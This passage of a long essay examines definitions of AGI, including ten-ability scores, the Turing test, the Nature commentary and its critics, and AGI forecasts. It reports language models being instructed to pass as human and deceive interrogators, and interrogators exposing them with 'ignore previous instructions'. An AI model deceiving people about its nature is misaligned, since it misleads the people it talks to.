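| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, a part of reasoning in which the solver must notice that a hidden rule has changed. Newer models might well do better. Hendrycks and colleagues relate adaptation to ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose quickly in 2026.

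They did not score a child, but their pass marks allow a rough estimate. A four-year-old would almost certainly score zero on the first four abilities. Points for science and history require top marks in exams that American pupils take near the end of school. The easiest mathematics includes sums with five-digit numbers, and a solver earns no points on the puzzles for inferring rules without doing at least as well as the average person.

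The child would do better at memory. One working-memory task is to repeat a sentence in a deeper voice and make it sound like a question. To test long-term storage, an examiner might introduce several cartoon aliens by name and ask about them two days later, or ask about a film after a similar delay. An ordinary child could earn some points for long-term storage, where both models got zero. She would also earn some for seeing, listening and talking. Her total might be fifteen or twenty points, but that is only a guess.

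The comparison with GPT-5 doesn't depend on that guess. With zero on the first four abilities, the child can score at most 60, so she would need almost full marks on the other six to beat GPT-5's 57. By this definition, GPT-5 is well ahead of a four-year-old, and GPT-4 probably is too.

It is less clear that the score measures intelligence at this end of the scale. An intelligent adult who had never been to school would lose nearly all of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics. A newborn baby would get the same zero as the four-year-old on the first four abilities. The scale was built to measure distance from an educated adult, and it is poorly suited to comparing anyone far below that level. Even most adults could not get full marks, because full marks on the puzzles about rules require doing better than about nine people in ten.

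### How to combine the abilities

Since the child is ahead on long-term memory and GPT-5 on mathematics, the ranking depends on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. An AI that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds to this problem by using geometric means, which multiply scores together instead of adding them, so that one very low score greatly lowers the result. In general knowledge, GPT-4 got full marks in four areas and zero in the fifth, popular culture and current affairs. The ordinary average of these scores is 80, but the geometric mean is 6.3, and would be zero if the calculation did not replace zeros with a tiny number.

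A strict geometric mean of all ten abilities gives GPT-5 zero because of its memory and the four-year-old zero because she can't read. An intelligent adult who never learned to read also gets zero. The method is sensible if every ability is essential, but plenty of people manage well without reading, so that assumption needs an argument too.

A critic on LessWrong objects to the memory tests. The rules forbid external tools, so a model cannot look things up in saved notes, and the critic is not surprised that GPT-5 scored zero. The rules do let the model write out its reasoning step by step, though this also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness elsewhere. The critic thinks the test partly measures how closely a machine resembles our picture of a single human mind. A machine made of several separable parts might be as capable as a person and still fail if an examiner switched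 some of them off.

Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that such workarounds are inefficient and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. That may be true, but one could test it by letting a system keep notes for several weeks. Forbidding notes makes sense, as it does in a school examination, if the aim is to find out which human abilities a model has, but the critic seems to be right if the aim is to find out what the system can do.

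*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises this kind of definition for specifying exactly whom it compares machines with, but notes that it also doesn't state whether a system may wait for someone to prompt it. This matters for the comparison with a four-year-old, who asks questions and invents games unprompted.

### Judging definitions by examples

Each of these objections uses an example to judge a definition against what people already recognise as intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition looks doubtful if a simple table scores higher than a child. Chollet's looks odd when a child scores higher than her father, and the ten-ability score looks wrong about an intelligent adult who never went to school.

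Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies Carnap's four criteria for explication to the concept of intelligence. A definition of intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres fails Carnap's requirement that a new concept should resemble the old one, because being intelligent does not ordinarily mean running fast. We reject this definition even though it is exact, simple and easy to measure with a stopwatch.

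Chen examines six proposals: IQ scores, solving complex problems, maximising reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently, and predicting. He prefers prediction but thinks it leaves out how predictions lead to useful behaviour, so he defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. The addition helps distinguish a child from a weather model. The model may forecast rain better than any person, but it gains nothing from the forecast, whereas a child who sees dark clouds can run indoors.

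Even Legg and Hutter, who want a formal definition of intelligence, check theirs against intuition. They apply their formula to a series of simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores lower than one that learns which actions are rewarded, which in turn scores lower than one that remembers more of its past. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter repeatedly remark that this is the order we would intuitively expect.

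We need at least some reliable judgements about intelligence to tell a good definition from a bad one. If such judgements meant nothing before there was a definition, nobody could say what was wrong with using the 100-metre run to define intelligence.

But the familiar examples fit more than one definition, and those definitions can give conflicting answers when applied to a child and a language model. Chen describes how Carnap met a similar problem with "probability" and decided that people were using the word both for the degree to which evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. Much of the argument over probability came from treating rival definitions as answers to one question. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues may be measuring what a mind can do now and Chollet how well it learns, in which case GPT-5 could be ahead of a four-year-old in one sense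 and behind her in the other.

Chen would not welcome that result, because he wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing for two people as for two machines. He worries that using one word for two concepts will cause misunderstandings. But the word already covers both concepts, and giving them separate names would probably cause fewer misunderstandings than forcing them into one definition.

### When intuition is what needs correcting

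A definition that disagrees with intuition may also be right. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that humans, the most popular example of general intelligence, are not general. Evolution made us good at what we needed for survival, such as moving around and recognising things. We feel general, they say, because we can't see what we are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, possibly the greatest human chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers now play far better.

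Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with the ability to do everything well. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so in practice they can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems.

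Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by "general". The argument about blind spots shows that being human-like is not the same as being good at everything. But we can still call an adult smarter than a four-year-old, because that comparison doesn't require either of them to be able to do everything.

Intuition has been rightly corrected before. Zoologists established that whales are not fish, and thermometers replaced touch as the standard for judging temperature. In both cases the new concept mostly agreed with the old one and led to new discoveries. A definition of intelligence could also justify correcting intuition. If scores on Legg and Hutter's measure predicted which machines would make scientific discoveries, it would be reasonable to take a surprising result about the child seriously. So far, neither their measure nor Chollet's has that kind of support,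 partly because nobody can calculate them.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI as a goal with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do and can also fill gaps in human ability. They would judge progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, and the ten-ability definition because human abilities are not truly general. The first objection seems too harsh, since a scale can rank two systems even if no system can reach the top.

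They propose comparing a child and a model by giving both the same new tasks and timing them. This is practical, but the word "important" leaves open which tasks to choose. A four-year-old who learns to put on her shoes has learned something important to her parents, while an employer might care more about how quickly a model learns a new accounting program.

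## The Turing test and the 2026 claim that AI is generally intelligent

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and then declined to define "machine" or "think". He wrote that if the answer depended on how people normally use those words, it would have to be found by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a closely related but much less ambiguous one.

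Turing's new question was about a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Both witnesses try to pass for the person, and the machine may lie. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness pauses for half a minute before adding 34,957 to 70,764, then gives an answer that is 100 too low.

Turing saw that a machine might think and still lose the game because it did not think like a person. He admitted that this was a strong objection, but said it need not worry us if a machine could play well. Playing well would therefore be evidence of thinking, but playing badly would show little, so the game is only half of an operational definition. It is also unclear how much Turing meant to say about intelligence. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily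 Nous, Kenny Easwaran points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

Turing also suggested that programmers might imitate a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks small children already have nearly everything that matters in intelligence, would presumably expect programming the child's mind to be the hard part.

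### GPT-4.5 plays the game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes an experiment, first announced in 2025, that closely followed Turing's design. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human and gave a reason. A typical conversation had about eight messages.

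Jones and Bergen told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it some recent news and details of the set-up. In some games they also told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. For comparison they included OpenAI's older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. The table shows the percentage of games in which interrogators chose each system over the real person.

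| System | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45 | 65 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26 | 47 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 |

Across both groups, interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human 73 per cent of the time, and LLaMa with the persona 56 per cent. Jones and Bergen counted both as passing, because the interrogators were no better than chance at picking out the person. Longer conversations did not help much. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports a repeat with 205 new people and 15-minute conversations. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, but ELIZA only 17 per cent.

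Interrogators who noticed no difference between GPT-4.5 and a person would have chosen GPT-4.5 as the human about half the time. These interrogators chose it in 73 per cent of the games, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their choices would have identified the human correctly in 73 per cent of the games. The result therefore does not quite show that nobody could tell the machine from a person, which is how people often describe a pass.

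In 61 per cent of games the interrogators made small talk, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style, such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed. Some wrote that they could "just tell". They were right most often when they had typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. They also tended to be right when they noticed that a witness didn't know something any AI would know.

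### What a pass measures

Chollet had complained in 2019 that tests of this kind avoid defining intelligence and leave that to unreliable judges who have no clear definition either. The experiment supports him on unreliability. But the judges did not need a definition of intelligence to say who was human, a question to which Jones and Bergen knew the right answer. The lack of a definition becomes a problem when someone treats a verdict about who is human as a verdict about who is intelligent.

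The results show that performance on the Turing test can differ widely from intelligence. GPT-4o could translate, write programs and explain contract law, but it did no better than ELIZA, which could do little more than turn people's remarks into questions. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it was given a persona, though the persona is very unlikely to have doubled its intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", and that the models won by making mistakes as a human would.

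A more intelligent model might have worked out for itself how to seem human, but plenty of intelligent adults would fail to pass for a teenager from another country. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) summarises objections that Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford published in 1995, including that judges in the Loebner competition, a regular Turing test, took a person for a machine because the person wrote long, informative paragraphs. If judges knew that children might take part, they would probably recognise a four-year-old dictating to a typist as human almost at once. She would beat GPT-4o on the test without being smarter than it.

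Turing's own forecast would have been an even weaker standard. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. ELIZA nearly met that standard, since the Prolific participants were right only 73 per cent of the time against it.

### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a commentary by four academics at the University of California San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (a different Bergen) and David Danks. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

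1. General intelligence has no sharp boundary, and any exact threshold would be arbitrary.
2. People can still recognise paradigm cases. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.
3. We credit other people with intelligence because of their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
4. It is only fair to judge machines by the same kind of evidence.
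5. Current language models provide this evidence, and more of it than we usually ask of a person.
6. General intelligence is the best explanation of the evidence, so current models have it.

Philosophers call the last step an inference to the best explanation. A doctor makes one when she infers measles from a rash and a fever. Neither symptom proves measles on its own, but together they may leave little doubt.

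According to Johnson's description for the University of California, the commentary sorts the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and do not require the third because so few humans reach it.

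Most four-year-olds cannot read, so they would fail even the Turing-test tier. Since humans are the paradigm case of general intelligence, the tiers cannot be requirements for it. We consider a small child generally intelligent for other reasons: she picks up new words and games quickly, copes with unfamiliar situations, and will almost certainly grow into an adult who can read. The commentary makes a good case that models can do much that she can't, but it does not show that they have what makes us call her intelligent.

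### A machine made of answers

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table could handle any task that consists of typed questions and answers. He says nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence cannot be the same thing as doing the tasks.

Ned Block had worked out a version of this objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers had listed every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second message, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. Every reply is sensible because the programmers have already approved it. Block said the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence on display belonged to the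 programmers.

The table would grow very quickly with the length of the conversation. Suppose the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn. In a typical five-minute game the judge sent about four messages, so the machine would need about 1,000⁴ = 10¹² replies, which a data centre could store. At the pace of the 15-minute games, the judge would send about 44 messages in an hour, and the machine would need 10¹³² replies, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

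Maudlin says that the table's size is irrelevant because the example is about the concept of intelligence. He is right that the example refutes anyone who defines intelligence as giving the right replies. But Chen and colleagues use replies as evidence of intelligence, and size matters to that use. Since nobody could build the hour-long table, anything that keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour must be producing its replies in some other way. Maudlin answers that language models now prove an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what is in dispute.

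Maudlin's better argument is that treating a machine's answers with more suspicion than a person's is just using all the evidence, including where the answers come from. When we talk to a person, we know that a human brain is producing the answers, usually without help from a phone. He compares this to judging at a glance whether something in a grocer's shop is real fruit, which works well until you learn that people have been making convincing imitations. Then you ought to look more closely.

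A calculation partly supports him. Suppose the chance of a good answer to some question is 0.9 if the speaker understands the subject and 0.3 if the speaker is only echoing similar text. A good answer then triples the odds of understanding. If those odds start at 99 to 1 for an educated adult, they rise to 297 to 1. If they start at 1 to 9 for a machine, they rise only to 1 to 3, so doubt is still reasonable. But if the question is so unusual that echoing would succeed only one time in a hundred, and the chance with understanding is still 0.9, a good answer multiplies the odds by 90, which raises the machine's from 1 to 9 to 10 to 1. Knowing that something is a machine can justify asking harder questions, but enough good answers should outweigh the initial doubt.

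Maudlin does not accept this. When another commenter asked whether a machine's performance alone could ever convince him, he said no. He could defend that answer by supposing that some process other than intelligence can produce good replies, even to new questions. Further good replies could not then settle whether the machine was intelligent, because either process would produce them. People would have to say which processes count as intelligence, and why.

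### Saying what intelligence would be

The philosopher Edward Feser objects that we must state what intelligence is before we can say that a machine has it. Taken as a general rule, this is Socrates' demand for a definition, and Chen and colleagues can give the usual reply that people recognise clear cases without one. But the demand has more force when both sides accept the clear cases and still disagree.

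Some critics say that general intelligence requires a body. The commentary calls this requirement human-centred bias, and mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who communicates only by radio. Daniel Story notes on Daily Nous that the commentary itself defines general intelligence by what humans can do. If controlling one's movements is one of those abilities, he says, the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent.

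Other critics say that a generally intelligent being must form its own goals. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as giving accurate answers only when asked, would count as intelligent. A commenter on another philosophy blog, Leiter Reports, answers that people imagined a god behind the oracle, who had purposes and chose to wait for questions (*Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, 2026). The agreed examples cannot show whether forming goals or moving about is essential to intelligence, because humans do both and calculators do neither.

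Someone in the same discussion calls intelligence a cluster concept, which is close to Wittgenstein's view of games. A blog post, *Turing cycles*, similarly describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, and concludes that AI has it in one sense but not in another. That is probably the right answer to the commentary's title, but it is not much use until somebody says which abilities they are asking about. Feser's demand is reasonable to that extent.

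### Test scores and judgement

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the reply Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published in *Nature*, argues that the commentary mistakes success on benchmarks for intelligence. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Companies often train models on the benchmarks themselves or on similar material, so a high score may reveal little about how well a model handles anything else. As a warning, the paper mentions pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen, which nobody takes as evidence that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

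Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident answer. Chen and colleagues respond to worries about errors by pointing out, correctly, that people have false memories and biases too. But a commenter on Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her own knowledge is weak. That makes her a better adviser than one who is wrong equally often but can't warn you beforehand.

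Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that similar behaviour alone provides "no insight" into whether the processes behind it support good judgement. This is too strong, because the experiment revealed a difference by comparing how people and models behaved when the evidence was weak. That gives good reason to use more searching tests, but little reason to give up on behavioural evidence.

They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. But firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool, and a four-year-old is intelligent without adding anything to productivity. Some of their other evidence has dated quickly. They play down AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, saying that the models mostly recombined known techniques, but AI systems have since solved much harder problems.

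### One black box or two

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison between people and machines altogether. Vannacci argues that we have no explanation of human behaviour that leaves out intelligence, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from statistics. On this view, there is no need to suppose that the models are intelligent unless somebody finds behaviour that this mechanism cannot explain.

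Saying that a system "predicts the next word" explains less than Vannacci suggests. To predict the next line of a correct proof that nobody has written before, a system has to find that line, and calling this prediction does not explain how it does so. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful."

Researchers have begun to identify the mechanisms inside language models. A commenter on Leiter Reports cites Anthropic's work on "induction heads", parts of a model that look back for an earlier use of the current word and copy what came after it. If a story has mentioned a "Mrs Plimsworth", an induction head can help the model supply the surname the next time "Mrs" appears, even if the name was never in its training data. Nobody could have inferred this mechanism from the general description of how language models work.

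The same commenter answers the related charge that models only interpolate, meaning they fill in the gaps between examples they have seen. With two or three variables, it is easy to see whether a new point lies between old ones. But text varies in so many ways at once that nearly every new input lies outside the range of the old ones, so the charge is hard even to state precisely.

Vannacci's test would also discount human behaviour as evidence of intelligence if neuroscientists explained everything people do in terms of signals between cells, as they may one day. It seems more sensible to say that they would have discovered what human intelligence consists of. Vannacci is right that nobody seriously doubts human intelligence, since we formed the concept from our own case. That justifies some of Maudlin's caution about machines, but it doesn't make their behaviour irrelevant.

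### Moving the goalposts

Supporters of AI often complain that critics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* gives the example of chess, which people treated as a sign of thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. It also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" to exclude machines. The article notes that hardly anyone reported it when GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test.

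Some people do change a standard because they dislike the conclusion, but people may also have learned, as with chess, that the old test was a poor sign of what they cared about. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. But Deep Blue was good only at chess, so it would have been silly to keep treating chess as a sign of general intelligence in machines.

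Critics of the Turing test are not moving the goalposts if they repeat objections made long before GPT-4.5 passed it, such as Block's in 1981 or Hayes and Ford's in 1995. They also have a stronger case if they can name something the test missed, such as the difference between GPT-4o and ELIZA. The charge of moving the goalposts is fairer against someone who demands perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, because most people would fail to meet those standards too.

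Critics can also say in advance what would satisfy them. When someone on Leiter Reports asked sceptics to do this, one reply described a machine that reliably handles every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction. No single human could do that, so it is a harsh standard for human-level intelligence, but a sceptic who accepted it could not easily abandon it later.

The standard for AGI can also be lowered. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse the commentary of weakening the term, which they say originally meant robust competence in unfamiliar conditions and the pursuit of goals without supervision. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition as an early statement of this meaning. But that definition measures only how much reward an agent obtains, regardless of its internal workings, so it fits poorly with their complaint about judging by behaviour. The physicist Mark Gubrud, who introduced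 the term in 1997, used it for systems that rival the human brain and can do nearly any industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. His standard is higher than the commentary's, but it does not require a machine to form its own goals.

The term also has financial consequences for companies. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft revised in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and a panel of experts must verify any announcement that it has. The panel would have to decide how autonomous is "highly" and which work counts as valuable, questions that philosophers could debate for years.

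## Forecasting AI progress without an agreed definition

A forecast must eventually be judged true or false, so forecasters can't wait for philosophers to agree on what "AGI" means. Some write a detailed definition in advance, and others appoint judges to decide later whether AGI has been achieved. Forecasters can also avoid the term and extrapolate a trend in something measurable.

### Every task and every occupation

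Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. AI Impacts asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked another 774 about "full automation of labor", which would arrive when every occupation was "fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do the job better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts told both groups to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

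Each researcher gave three estimates, such as the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50 per cent in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

The date for automating every occupation should be no later than the date for automating every task. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do the surgeon's job. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups probably had similar opinions about AI. Yet the group asked about occupations gave a date 69 years later.

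Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupation group had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" does not bring to mind. They may have pictured more physical work, or they may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction. That last mistake is easy to make, since even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of this kind of research, states that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability.

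Both groups had a definition, so the lack of one can't explain the gap. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts had also tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered. Readers can still interpret a definition differently from one another, even when it is clear to the person who wrote it.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the researchers named the year by which they would give machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance for certain fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

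In September 2026 AI Impacts published the next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives the new dates. The table shows the date at which each survey's combined forecast reached 50 per cent.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
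| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The newest answers date from December 2024, so they don't capture researchers' reactions to the models of 2025 and 2026. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts recruits from.

AI Impacts also asked about particular tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a song that listeners can't tell from a hit artist's, and these forecasts were steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved earlier by one year on average, while the date for machines being able to do every task moved by 13 years and the date for every occupation by 48. This is partly because most of these tasks were expected within about ten years, so their dates had less room to move.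 Forecasters also know roughly what they mean by a machine that folds laundry.

### Two checklists on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and are scored on the results. Anyone who writes a question there must set out in advance how its outcome will be decided. Two of the site's best-known questions define AGI by a list of tests that one system must pass.

The easier list belongs to Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The system must:

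- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won a silver prize in the Loebner competition;
- get 90 per cent on questions about what a pronoun refers to, where the answer takes common sense;
- reach the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, working from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

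The harder question is about the first "general" system. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio and uses judges who are trying to expose the machine. It must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions, average at least 90 per cent on a large set of exam questions from many subjects, and solve 90 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt.

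In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for the weakly general system and October 2032 for the general one. In August 2025, the forecast for the weakly general system had been April 2027, so it moved 16 months later in less than a year. AI models improved quickly on almost every measure during that time.

This makes sense because forecasters are predicting when somebody will show that one system meets all four conditions, rather than when machines will become capable. Some of those conditions are now awkward to meet. The Loebner competition no longer takes place, and past SAT questions are all over the web, so a company would have to make a special effort to train a model on fewer than ten exams. Even a much better model might not resolve the question, because its developer has no reason to satisfy a list from 2020.

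The opposite error is also possible. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small play-money prediction market, raises the objection that a rigid system that can't develop really new abilities for itself might still meet the harder list. Metaculus requires a "single unified" system, so an engineer can't just combine a chatbot with a robot that builds model cars. But the engineer could train one system on model cars, exam questions and programming problems until it passed, and that system might still be unable to assemble a bookcase.

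The Ferrari is on the list because a machine that could build one from instructions would probably be able to build many other things. That inference is reasonable unless somebody has prepared the machine for the Ferrari in particular. The Manifold market put the chance that the list is too weak at 76 per cent. The market would be settled by whether the person who posted it felt comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the result still depended on someone's judgement despite the careful wording.

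### Leaving the decision to a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, relies on judgement from the start. Its *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year project that regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In spring 2026 the institute asked whether most of its expert panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It gave them a demanding definition that required AGI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

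The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance. If it happens before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, which is an 80 per cent chance that it happens before 2100 multiplied by a 50 per cent chance that, if so, it happens by 2050. That is lower than a headline saying "experts expect AGI in 2050" would suggest.

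A panel can apply a definition to cases nobody foresaw, as a jury does when it decides on intent. It can reject a system trained only to meet a list of conditions, and it can ignore a condition that has become pointless.

When a panel of experts will settle a question, forecasters are partly predicting how the panel will judge it. If experts start using "AGI" more loosely, the answer could change even if the machines don't. Such forecasts are also easy to misread, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself had to revise a report after making an error over an earlier question of this kind. Suppose every panellist expects 30 per cent of the panel to describe progress as rapid. This is a prediction about the share of votes and doesn't mean that rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance. All the panellists might think it almost impossible that a majority will choose "rapid".

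A written definition does not guarantee that the judges will agree, either. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. The sample is small, but the respondents had read the same definition and could try the same systems, and they still disagreed about whether AGI already exists. If the judges were drawn from this group, the result would depend on who was chosen.

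OpenAI and Microsoft had a different reason for including an expert panel in their 2025 agreement, since OpenAI stood to gain from announcing AGI. The companies needed a decision they would both accept more than they needed experts with the correct concept of intelligence. The people arguing on LessWrong have no such arrangement, but two people making a bet can agree on a judge.

### Trends that need no definition

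METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can handle. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the tasks to a model. Models usually do well on short tasks and worse on long ones. A model's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which it would succeed half the time.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. METR later found that its method had made recent values up to 20 per cent too high. In May it reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so nobody knows the current value.

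To forecast from this, one needs only a starting value and a doubling time. Several recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, there would be 11.5 doublings by January 2030:

16 × 2^11.5 ≈ 46,000 hours

which is about 23 years of full-time work. With a doubling time of seven months, which METR found for the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the same calculation gives about 1,500 hours, or nine months of work. Both forecasts are clear without a definition of intelligence, and METR could in principle check them, although it would need people to spend months or years on the tasks first.

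The time horizon leaves out work that is hard to mark, such as calming a customer or deciding which project is worth doing. It also depends on the choice of tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. In the second quarter of 2024, models succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Yet on METR's tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a time horizon of only an hour. The workers judged whether the output was at least minimally good enough, which is probably an easier standard to meet than requiring a program to run correctly.

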